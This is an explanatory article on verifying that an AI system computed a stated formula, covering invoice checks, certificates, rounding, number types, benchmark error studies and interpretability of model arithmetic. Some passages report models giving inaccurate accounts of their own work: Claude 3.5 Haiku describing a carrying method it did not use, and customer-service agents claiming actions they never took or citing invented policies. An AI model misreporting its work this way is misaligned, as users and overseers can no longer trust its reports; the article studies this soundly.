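# Verifying that an AI system computed a stated formula: checkable and certified outputs

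## What it takes to verify that an AI computed a stated formula

Verifying that an AI system computed a stated formula means showing that the number it returned is the value of an expression the user chose, using evidence other than the system's own claim. Sometimes the user also wants to know that the system ran the expression. The methods come from accounting, software verification and cryptography, which dealt with untrusted calculations long before language models existed. They matter more now that people give invoices, loan terms and laboratory results to AI systems, because the errors these systems make are hard to spot by looking at the figures.

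A formula here is an expression with named inputs and fixed operations, such as A + B − C. A binding assigns particular values, with their units, to the names. If an invoice has A = 1,250.00 for goods, B = 349.95 for delivery and C = 99.90 for a discount, all in one currency, the formula gives 1,500.05. Businesses already use machines to check this expression. Peppol's *BR-CO-13*, a rule of the Peppol network for electronic invoices, requires the total before value added tax (VAT) to equal the sum of the line amounts, minus allowances, plus charges. A validator recomputes this amount, rounds it to two decimals and compares it with the total on the invoice. In Peppol's version of the rule for tax data, a mismatch counts as "fatal".

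An AI system's answer may be computed by its language model or by a separate program, and the two cases call for different evidence. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, or a few digits. When a model answers 1,500.05 unaided, it generates the number token by token, as it does words. Many models can also make a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to run a program such as a calculator. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, runs the program and returns the result. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a system in which a model checks mathematics. When the model finishes writing a tool request, the system interrupts its writing, sends the request to a mathematical toolbox, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again to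 continue from there.

A check is useful even when a model is good at arithmetic. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 additions and multiplications, some very long. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right. Its three mistakes, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones, so a user could not tell from a single answer whether it was right.

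### Four claims

"The AI computed it" can assert any of the following about the invoice:

1. Formula claim: A + B − C is the expression the user meant.
2. Input claim: 1,250.00, 349.95 and 99.90 are the right values for A, B and C.
3. Value claim: the reported number equals the formula's value under the binding the system used.
4. Run claim: the reported number came from running the formula.

Each of the four claims can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the user wanted the amount to pay including VAT. The system reads the three amounts correctly, computes A + B − C and reports 1,500.05. With VAT at 20%, the customer owes 1,800.06. Checking the result against A + B − C won't reveal the mistake, because it was the formula claim that failed.

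The system may also do the arithmetic correctly on a misread input. For example, it could read the delivery charge as 394.95, with two digits swapped, and report 1,545.05. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a similar problem in a system that compares an agent's statements with signed records of its tool calls. On a benchmark with planted errors, answers in the top trust category were correct 98.7% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the record was valid but the tool's own data were wrong.

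The value claim fails when a calculator that keeps only whole units drops the cents and returns 1,500. (Number types and rounding cause many such surprises.) It seems more useful to take "run" weakly, to mean that something meant to carry out those operations started on those inputs and its output is the number on the page. If a faulty run didn't count as a run of the formula, the run claim would already contain the value claim. But people do ask whether a calculator was faulty, and that question only makes sense if a run can go wrong.

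The remaining case is a correct number that the model didn't compute. The model finds "Total: 1,500.05" at the foot of the invoice and copies it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other ways to reach a correct answer without a sound procedure, including memorization and errors that happen to cancel. For example, a calculation that rounds delivery up to 350.00 and then subtracts 99.95 instead of 99.90 also gives 1,500.05.

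Written working also does not settle whether a model ran the stated formula. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that cut worked solutions to four- and six-digit problems short at various points and asked models for the answer. Many models could already give it before the first line of working. Accuracy then dropped sharply and recovered only near the end. The models could have been completing the arithmetic at that point or verifying an answer they had all along, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A model can also state that it followed a procedure when it did not.

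Mohsenvand proves a bound for chains of calculations that carries over to the invoice. A wrong final answer needs at least one wrong part, so the chances add up:

Pr[wrong total] ≤ Pr[wrong formula] + Pr[wrong binding] + Pr[wrong value]

Most of the technical work on verification reduces the last term towards zero but doesn't change the others. If a system misreads one invoice in a thousand, a flawless proof of its arithmetic still leaves about one wrong total in a thousand. The sum has no term for the run claim, because a total can be right even if the formula was never run.

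### Checkers, certificates and what stays on trust

A specification is a precise statement of what a correct output must satisfy. For the invoice, the specification is that the output y must equal A + B − C under the given binding. A checker is a program or procedure that accepts or rejects y without trusting whoever produced it.

Some checkers need extra data from the producer, called a certificate. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues explain the idea with greatest common divisors. Say a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, and supplies the numbers 1 and −2 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 36, and that 1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide that combination, which is 12, so the checker can rule out a larger common divisor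 without searching for one. The invoice can be checked without a certificate, using only the three inputs and the total.

A checker is sound if it rejects wrong answers, always or with a stated probability. It is complete if a correct answer can always come with evidence the checker accepts. Casting out nines, an old bookkeeping check that compares remainders on division by nine, is complete but not sound. For example, 125,000 + 34,995 − 9,990 = 150,005, with amounts in cents. The three amounts on the left leave remainders of 8, 3 and 0, so the total should leave the same remainder as 8 + 3 − 0 = 11, which is 2, and 150,005 does. A correct total always passes, but the wrong total 150,050 passes too, because swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of nine.

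Casting out nines lets a random wrong total through about one time in nine, but it gives no soundness guarantee against a prover who wants to cheat, because swapping digits in the correct total passes every time. *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation* (Vu, Setty and colleagues, 2013) states the stricter requirement that cryptographers use. A prover sends an answer and a verifier questions it. If the answer is correct and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability 1. If the answer is wrong, the verifier accepts with probability below some small ε. This probability comes from the verifier's own random choices, so a prover cannot evade the check by picking a convenient error.

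The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check to be reliable. When a buyer recomputes the invoice in a spreadsheet, the trusted base includes the spreadsheet, the computer, and the way the three amounts got from the invoice into the cells. The AI system that first proposed 1,500.05 is outside it. This is why checkers appeal to some people in AI safety. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes the point about proofs, which a checker can validate even if the system that wrote them is misaligned, meaning that its aims don't match its makers'.

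Even a small trusted base can contain errors. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, shipped checkers alongside its programs, and for years one of its designers defended them by saying that such simple programs could be assumed correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) gives the reasoning, which is that an error escapes notice only if the program errs and the checker then misses it. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove the checkers correct, they found a mistake in the one-page checker for maximum matchings, which pair up points of a network along its links. The checker never confirmed that the pairs were links of the network.

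### When recomputing is enough

Checking A + B − C takes as much work as computing it. The total depends on every digit of every input, so a checker that skips a digit will accept a wrong total on some invoice. Once the checker has read every digit, computing the total takes little more work. Working backwards, by adding the discount C to the total and comparing the result with A + B, saves nothing because it also takes two operations and a comparison.

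The natural check is to redo the sum, as the invoice validators do. Two precautions matter more than a sophisticated method. The recomputation should take its inputs from the invoice rather than the model's transcription of it, or it will miss any digits the model swapped. It should also use a different tool from the one under suspicion, since a calculator that drops cents would repeat the error.

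Recomputing isn't the obvious choice when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. For maximum matching, Alkassar and colleagues report that LEDA's algorithm and its implementation take up 15 pages, while the checker takes up one. A user with a certificate can check the answer without trusting the program that found it.

A verifier cannot recompute a formula when some of its inputs are private. For example, a supplier might show a buyer the total but not the discount, because the discount would reveal what other customers pay. One solution is to have a third party whom both sides trust examine the figures, as European data protection law does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming trade secrecy over an automated credit assessment must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which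 then weighs the competing rights. Another solution is a cryptographic proof of execution, which can show that a program gave a certain output on inputs the verifier never sees.

Someone who relies on an answer but did not run the computation can check it by recomputing it, provided they have the formula and the inputs and the computation is small. A tax office, for example, can add up an invoice as well as the firm that sent it. For a large computation, the provider could hand over a complete record of every step, but Vu and colleagues point out that reading and checking such a record takes as much work as the computation itself. In their protocols, the verifier instead asks a few unpredictable questions about the record. These protocols make sense only when the whole exchange takes the verifier less work than running the computation locally, which is never the case for an invoice with three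 amounts.

Recomputing also tests only the value claim, which is that the AI's number equals the formula's result. No matter how much compute is available, a second run can't show how the AI produced the first number.

### Is the right number enough?

People disagree about whether that limit matters. Alkassar and colleagues write that once a verified checker accepts an answer, the method that produced it is "of no concern to the user". This is hard to dispute for the invoice, because a buyer who owes 1,500.05 owes it however the seller calculated it.

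The usual reason to care how a system reached an answer is reliability. A system that copies the total from the foot of the page will copy a wrong total just as readily, so *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* calls final-answer accuracy a weak proxy for whether the process was sound. This argument applies only to answers nobody has checked. If a firm tests fifty invoices and trusts the system on the next ten thousand, it depends on the procedure, because nothing else carries over from the tested invoices to the rest.

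Another reply is that a procedure can matter apart from its result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined the successes of three AI agents, built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as stating a policy that did not exist or claiming an action the agent had not taken. The exact figures deserve little weight, because a language model did the judging and all three agents are well behind current ones. Still, an agent can send a refund to the right account after misinforming the customer, which is a harm in itself. A correct end state is therefore not enough when the procedure includes duties to people, but this reply does not apply to bare arithmetic, which has no such side effects.

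Auditors deal with both kinds. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), separates recalculation, which checks the mathematical accuracy of information, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure or control that company staff performed. It also requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company supplies, or the controls over it, which corresponds to checking the input claim. Under the standard, asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. By the same reasoning, a model's assurance that it ran the formula would be the weakest evidence available. Reproducibility requires less than an audit does. A colleague who wants the same number next year needs a record of the formula, the binding and the software version, but not proof of who ran what.

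The law sometimes requires an explanation of the original run. The Austrian case began when a mobile telephone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The information she later received from the assessment company, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court saw clear signs that a different assessment had led to the refusal, so checking the arithmetic behind that score would not have explained the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. She needed the explanation to contest the decision.

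US lending law accepts either kind of assurance. Under eCFR's *Determination of annual percentage rate*, part of Regulation Z, a lender complies by reading the rate off the official tables and following their instructions, or by using any other tool that gives a rate within one eighth of a percentage point of the prescribed one, or a quarter of a point for irregular loans. If a faulty tool produces a wrong rate, the error is not in itself a violation as long as the lender used the tool in good faith, stops using it on discovering the fault and reports the fault in writing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.22*, adds that the lender must have taken reasonable steps to verify the tool beforehand.

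Both routes depend on the rate being defined by a method. The regulation defines it as the result of the actuarial method or the United States Rule method, because "the yearly cost of credit" has no single value until someone chooses a method. The formula for such a quantity therefore includes the procedure for computing it.

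## Stating the formula so that it has one answer

A + B − C looks safer than an annual percentage rate, yet two computers that both work as designed can return different results for it. To rule that out, the user has to settle eight details before anything runs. For the invoice, they could be:

1. Names: A is the total for goods, B is the delivery charge and C is the discount.
2. Units: all three amounts are in euros.
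3. Signs: C is a positive number, and the formula subtracts it.
4. Order of operations: add B to A, then subtract C.
5. Number type: whole cents.
6. Rounding: once, at the end, to the nearest cent, with half a cent going up.
7. Permitted range: no amount is negative or above 10 million, and C is at most A + B.
8. Missing values: a missing delivery charge or discount counts as zero, and a missing goods total means there is no answer.

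Peppol's validators check this total with one line of code that settles much of the list. It specifies the rounding and sets the number type by reading the amounts as decimals. It also has separate cases for invoices without charges, without allowances and without either, and leaves any missing amount out of the sum.

Signs are easy to get wrong because a discount can be a positive number to subtract or a negative number to add. Documentation for Norway's electronic invoice format mixes the two. The description on anskaffelser.dev's *cbc TaxExclusiveAmount* page gives the total as line amounts "plus" allowances (discounts) plus charges, while the binding rule on the same page subtracts the allowances. A programmer who followed the description would bill 1,699.85 for the invoice, too much by twice the discount. Language models also make sign errors. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a test on company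 finances, the small model Ministral 3 8B dropped the minus sign in every change it got wrong, so that −11.30 became 11.30.

A formula needs brackets wherever a reader could group its terms differently. "Goods less discount and delivery" could mean A − C + B, which is 1,500.05, or A − (C + B), which is 800.15. Precedence rules also differ between programs. Excel evaluates −2^2 as 4, while the equivalent expression in Python gives −4, as in ordinary algebra. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in translating mathematics into formal languages, has a category for such precedence errors.

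Units include scale as well as currency. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a request for a company's figures in units of 10,000 renminbi. The correct working capital was −19,368.16, and a small model returned −1,936.82. In *FinMTM* (2026), models mixed up percentages and basis points, which differ by a factor of 100. Without a stated unit, a checker may have nothing to compare. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues had a reference answer of 1080 for an index of host fish, with no unit. A model that reported the index on a scale from 0 to 1 wasn't wrong, so they dropped such quantities from the scoring.

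Counting a missing value as zero is risky when a program can't tell an absent item from one it failed to find. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test in which models read a patient's notes and compute a medical score or quantity, using one of 55 calculators. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the programs that generate the test's answer key and found one that looked up "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease". The lookup never found anything, so the program gave patients with liver disease no points for it.

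The European standard for electronic invoices sets no rounding rule (VATupdate, 2025), and businesses have to follow national law. German VAT rules require rounding half a cent up. At 19%, the tax on an item costing €1.50 is €0.285, which becomes €0.29. A program that rounds halves to the nearest even digit gives €0.28. The result also depends on when the seller rounds. The tax on three such items is €0.87 if the seller rounds the tax on each item, and €0.86 if only the total tax is rounded. Peppol's *cbc PayableRoundingAmount* defines a separate field, with its own currency code, for any amount added to round the sum payable, so a reader can see the adjustment.

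### When the number type changes the answer

Most programming languages store fractions in 64-bit floating point by default. This format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, and rounds after every operation, so two algebraically equivalent orders of operations can give different results. For example, A + B − C is exactly 1 when A = C = 10^16 and B = 1. At this size the format can hold only even whole numbers, so A + B rounds to 10^16, and (A + B) − C gives 0. Computing (A − C) + B instead gives 1, because each intermediate result can be stored exactly.

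Small decimals cause a different problem. Binary notation can't represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation can't represent 1/3, so the computer stores the nearest number it can. As a result, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10^−17 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.3 before adding 0.2 gives half that. The error is too small to matter in an amount of money, but a checker that tests whether the result equals 0 will reject it.

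Integer types are exact, but they have a largest value, which is 2,147,483,647 for signed 32-bit integers. In saturating arithmetic, common in signal processing, a result above that value is replaced by it. Then 2,000,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 gives 2,147,483,647, and subtracting 1,500,000,000 leaves 647,483,647 instead of 1,500,000,000. Arithmetic that wraps around from the largest value to the smallest gives the correct answer here, because the subtraction wraps back.

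Each of these errors has a simple cure:

- Whole cents turn 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 into 10 + 20 − 30, which is 0. In 64-bit integers they also cope with the two large examples, since the limit is about 92 quadrillion euros.
- Exact decimals also give 0 for 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3, but a decimal type can run out of digits. One with 16 digits would still lose the 1 in 10^16 + 1, which needs 17.
- Rationals store a numerator and a denominator as whole numbers of any length, so they get all three examples right. They can also divide by 3 without rounding, though the stored numbers may grow long.

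Amounts to pay can be stated in whole cents, but some inputs need more precision. In a 2021 message that Forsberg quoted on a mailing list about an invoice format, David Goodenough described selling 81,400 litres of milk at 30.672 pence a litre, which comes to £24,967.01. Rounding the price to whole pence first would have added £266.99.

### When an error bound is the better specification

For some formulas an exact answer is impossible or pointless. Square roots and logarithms usually have endless decimals, and measured inputs are uncertain to begin with. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, give the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine in his blood. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how fast his kidneys clear it:

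(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.24 mL/min

When a laboratory reports 1.4, the measured value was between 1.35 and 1.45, and the formula's result ranges from 24.4 to 26.2 over that interval. A specification can therefore accept any output within 0.1 of the formula's value without losing medically relevant information.

The tolerance has to fit the use. MedCalc-Bench accepts results from equations if they are within 5% of the correct answer. On the invoice, a 5% tolerance is €75, so it would accept the total of 1,545.05 that comes from misreading the delivery charge as 394.95. Tax law allows no such margin. When *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test on US income tax returns, accepted errors of up to $5 as an experiment, 15–20% more of the models' returns counted as correct.

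For floating point, a user can derive the bound instead of choosing it. Each operation has a relative error of at most u = 2^−53, so if the inputs are stored exactly, the error in (A + B) − C is at most about

u × (|A + B| + |A + B − C|)

For the invoice this is less than a trillionth of a euro, even allowing for inputs that binary can't store exactly, so rounding to cents at the end gives the right total. It can be larger than the answer when the answer is a small difference between large amounts. For A = C = 10^16 and B = 1, for example, it is about 1.1, which is more than the answer.

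### From a request to a formula

Users usually ask for the total "net of the discount, before tax" instead of writing A + B − C, so the system has to interpret the request. On the invoice, the phrase has at least three sensible readings. The total is 1,500.05 with delivery and 1,150.10 for the goods alone. If the seller quoted the discount with 20% VAT included, the discount is only 83.25 before tax, and the total with delivery is 1,516.70.

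Mohsenvand measured this step separately from the arithmetic. Sketchpad's dialogue adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that lets a language model write short programs for exact calculation. On a held-out set of 780 items, the model wrote the correct computation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. The certificate for Sketchpad's arithmetic doesn't detect the mistranslations, which affected about 7% of the word problems. The model is tiny by current standards, so that figure is a poor guide to a leading model's error rate. The same ordering probably holds for other models, since a request that already contains the formula leaves less to interpret.

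Some misreadings recur. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), the most frequent errors were in setting up the problem, such as misreading a percentage, a proportion or the word "double". Some answers marked wrong fit another reading of an ambiguous question. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists conditions that models ignored, added or misinterpreted. Unstated conditions are especially hard for models. *SemOPT* (2026) describes a system that turns descriptions of planning problems into mathematical models and then into code. Of the system's 40 remaining errors, 28 were in the mathematical model, most often in the constraints, and only 3 were in the code.

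Financial tests show a similar pattern when the question supplies the data. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), 35 errors (70%) came from applying the wrong formula or contract rule, and 7 were mistakes in arithmetic or counting days. *SAHM* (2026) attributes 70% of GPT-5's errors on accounting questions to a wrong or confused concept and 20% to calculation.

The mix of errors changes when the system has to find its own inputs. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the first error in 300 failures by AI agents that searched for financial data and computed ratios from it. In 87.7% of cases the first error was in the data, for example because the agent missed a figure or took one from the wrong period. It was in the formula in 8.6% and in the calculation in 2.7%. Some formula errors were subtle, such as using a closing balance where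 the definition calls for the average of the opening and closing balances. In all three studies, perfect arithmetic would have prevented only a minority of the failures.

Overall failure rates on money questions can mislead here. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that chatbots failed 57% of the time in a test by the technology firm Saturn. But an answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half the failures were omissions.

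Fixing the formula once can make tax calculations more accurate. In July 2025, the best model in *TaxCalcBench* got less than a third of returns right. By October 2026, GPT-6 with web search got 66% right (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026, *Law And Order*). When GPT-6 first translated the forms and their instructions into a program, 95% of returns were right, rising to 100% after it corrected the program against sample returns. With this method, the model interprets each instruction once, and people can test its interpretation before anyone files a return.

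The drawback is that a single misreading affects every return that depends on it. For the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 mistranslated the line that computes the refund, and the error affected every return with a refund. The test returns behind the perfect score also exercised only about 73% of the program's branches.

Medical calculators go wrong at both stages. Zhong and colleagues had one model write a program for each calculator in MedCalc-Bench and another read the inputs from the notes. The second model got 97.47% of the inputs right, but only 86.73% of the final answers were correct. A calculator needs about six inputs on average, so small error rates per input add up. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 had a wrong input. The other 66 came from problems with rounding, units, date boundaries or faulty rules in the program. One program searched for "cortisone" in the drug's name before it searched for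 "hydrocortisone", so it mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone. It returned an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, while the answer key had 6.029 mg.

Supplying the formula can greatly improve accuracy. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the calculator's specification to the prompt, one model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. But someone still has to choose the formula, and medical formulas have different versions. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) flagged 16 of the 55 calculators for their version, use or coefficients, including four that current guidelines had replaced. They argue that the version should be an explicit input. Even with the right formula and inputs, their models sometimes added an unrequested unit conversion.

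### Errors in the answer keys

The tests measure errors against an answer key, but the people and programs that write the key can also misread a request. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers in the original MedCalc-Bench were wrong or impossible to compute. One question required a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

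The 27% comes from repeated runs of one model, so physicians worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the key in 10 and with the model's new answers in 37. Because these were disputed cases, the key's overall accuracy is higher than 10 out of 50. Still, grading against the original key lowered the measured accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark, but its answer of 6.029 mg also looks wrong. Doctors usually treat 20 mg of hydrocortisone as equivalent to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, which gives 6.11 mg for this patient. Truncating 0.75/20 = 0.0375 to 0.037 before converting the dose gives 6.029 mg. Krohn-Grimberghe lists intermediate rounding in the steroid calculator among more than 20 errors in the benchmark's programs.

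The same problem occurs in tax programs on a smaller scale. Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells from tax programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 and had an AI coding tool compare each with a reference program. The tool proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were the model's mistakes, and the seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

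### Showing the formula before running it

A simple remedy is to show the user the formula and its bindings before anything runs. For the invoice, the screen could show "total before VAT = goods 1,250.00 + delivery 349.95 − discount 99.90, in euros". A user who wanted VAT included or delivery left out can see the problem immediately. The display should also give the source of each value, because 394.95 looks as plausible as 349.95 until someone compares it with the invoice.

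The clinical calculator in *LabFactory* (2026) does part of this. A model extracts the inputs with supporting evidence, and the calculator returns the inputs it used and a derivation. If the units or values look inconsistent, the system has the model extract them again. To catch a misreading, a user needs to see the same information before the calculation.

The runtime should generate the display from the formula it is about to execute. If the model writes a description for the user and separate code for the machine, the two can disagree, as the description and the rule did in the Norwegian documentation.

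Even a faithful display doesn't reveal every error. The steroid program would have shown the right drug, dose and conversion rule, because the mistake was in how the code matched names. Omissions are also hard to spot. In another of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model recorded no high cholesterol, so a heart-risk score was 4 instead of 5. A doctor who saw "high cholesterol: no" would catch this only by remembering the prescription. A user who doesn't know that a formula has a newer version will approve the old one. People who confirm dozens of correct formulas a day will probably stop reading them.

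No one can review a long formula before each use. The tax programs in *Law And Order* run to more than 10,000 lines. It makes more sense for experts to review and test such a program once, lock its version, and show each taxpayer only the inputs and any assumptions the program made about them.

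## Asking the model to do the arithmetic itself

Once the user has settled the formula and its inputs, the simplest way to get a value is to ask the model for it. At each position in the answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It picks the digits of the total this way, without an adding circuit like the one in a calculator.

A person adding on paper works from right to left, so each carry is known before it is needed. A model that answers straight away writes the leftmost digit first, which is harder because that digit can depend on the rightmost ones. For example, 4,999.98 + 0.01 is 4,999.99, but 4,999.98 + 0.02 is 5,000.00, so one extra cent changes every digit of the answer.

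Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

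The table entry takes part in the calculation. The same entry was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which is 1959 plus the volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as people learn to do in school. The researchers had found it using a different procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned separately how to add, so its account can be wrong without any intent to deceive. In a harder case, the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and the researchers found no evidence of a calculation. This is weaker evidence that the model's account was wrong, because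 their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even on short prompts.

Studies from 2026 look for the carry itself in longer calculations, with mixed results. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), researchers trained probes on Qwen3 and Gemma models that were adding three long numbers. A probe is a simple program that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. The information that determines the carry was hard to read in the early layers but became readable at layer 24, together with each column's own sum, so these models do seem to hold something like a carry.

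*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests whether Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, uses the carry, by trying to flip it inside the model. If the model used the carry as people do on paper, flipping it in the chosen problems would change only one digit of the answer. Swapping a learned part of the internal activity between the two problems in each of 64 pairs had this effect in 12.5% of cases for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version. Copying the activity directly from one problem to another never had this effect. The carry may be spread across the network, or the intervention may have been in the wrong place.

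*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication with a blank token before each digit of the answer. The model learned to store the incoming carry explicitly at that blank. The paper suggests that large models don't build an explicit carry because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

The methods can find traces of a calculation in a large model, but they can't yet confirm that the model carried out the operations in a stated formula such as A + B − C.

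### Writing out the steps

Long sums are easier for a model when it writes out its working. Each digit and carry it writes becomes part of the input for the next token, so it doesn't have to work out the whole sum before writing the first digit.

In the Olmo experiments, working step by step raised the fully trained model's accuracy on sums of two to six digits by 6.2 percentage points. Two versions from earlier in its training showed no clear gain from their own working, but they became more accurate when they answered from the fully trained model's working. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the text itself. Lines about carries also influenced what the fully trained model wrote next more than randomly chosen lines did.

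A model that writes out more steps also has more chances to make mistakes. The fully trained Olmo model often failed to stop writing on six-digit sums, so the researchers limited some of their analyses to four digits.

### Where leading models fail

In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 problems right, which gives an idea of how far current models can go. Mohsenvand fixed the scoring rule in advance and set 20 problems at each of eleven lengths, five for sums (from 10 to 1,000 digits per number) and six for products (from 2 to 20 digits per number). Every model received the same short prompt asking for the exact integer and had one attempt per problem. The three leading commercial models ran on 31 October 2026 with reasoning set to "high" and a limit of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together. A reply that used up the limit counted as wrong.

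| Model | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | All other problems | Total | Wrong within the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18/20 | 19/20 | 180/180 | 217/220 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 180/180 | 216/220 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18/20 | 9/20 | 180/180 | 207/220 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 6/20 | 0/20 | 150/180 | 156/220 | 46 |

The commercial models got every product right, and every sum of up to 100 digits. With one attempt per problem, the difference between 217 and 216 is not meaningful. Gemini scored lower mostly because of the token limit. In 9 of its 13 failures, the reply ran out of tokens, which a user would notice.

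The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are harder to notice because all seven were finished replies. They differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A dropped or repeated digit, which shifts every digit to its left, could explain the larger differences. A model produces a wrong digit in the same way as a right one, by picking a likely token, so nothing marks the error. A calculator can report an error when a number is too large for it, but a language model has no built-in check of this kind. If it makes a mistake in its working, the later steps build on it.

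### What a perfect score proves

An invoice total is far shorter than the sums that caused trouble, and a perfect record on short problems looks reassuring. How much it proves depends on the number of problems. Suppose a model gets each problem wrong with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets n problems in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that a perfect score leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability is 5%:

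p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system gets all 220 problems right, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1.4%. Only Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, achieved that score, and the case for its accuracy rests on a proof rather than on the sample. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5%. Each of the three commercial models got all 60 sums of up to 100 digits right, which gives a bound of 4.9%. For 20 correct answers out of 20 at a single length, the bound is 14%. The true error rates on short sums are probably far lower, but showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million problems without an error.

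The bound also applies only to problems drawn the same way. GPT-6.1 Sol's observed error rate of 1.4% combines 3 errors in 40 problems with 300- and 1,000-digit numbers and none in the other 180, so someone who adds only numbers of those lengths should expect an error rate closer to 3 in 40.

The digits matter as well as the length. When the digits of a sum are random, a column adds up to nine one time in ten, and only such a column passes on a carry that it would not have produced by itself. A carry that runs through six of these columns is therefore very rare in a random test. A shop whose prices end in 99 will encounter columns of nines much more often.

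A larger test would not remove this problem. Mohsenvand proves that when each step of a model can read the steps before it, as in written working, for any finite set of tests there is a network that passes them all and then makes an error on a longer run. The network in the proof is artificial, so the theorem doesn't predict that GPT-6.1 Sol will fail in this way, but it does mean that test results alone can't rule it out.

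### Asking again

A user can also ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. This works very well if the errors are independent. At an error rate of p = 1.4%, the probability that at least two of three answers are wrong is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.06%

If the model gets 1.4% of answers wrong and its errors are independent, at least two of three answers will be wrong about one time in 1,700, and two wrong answers would have to agree to win the vote. But if the model repeats the same mistake whenever it is asked the same question, the error rate stays at 1.4% no matter how often the user asks.

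Most cases lie between these extremes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the gain from voting as a factor that depends on how strongly errors correlate. On a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, which the paper takes as a sign that errors there were closer to independent than to identical. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If the errors of n voters have correlation γ, their vote is about as reliable as that of

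n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand answers are worth about ten. And if some questions lead most of the voters astray together, adding voters never recovers those questions.

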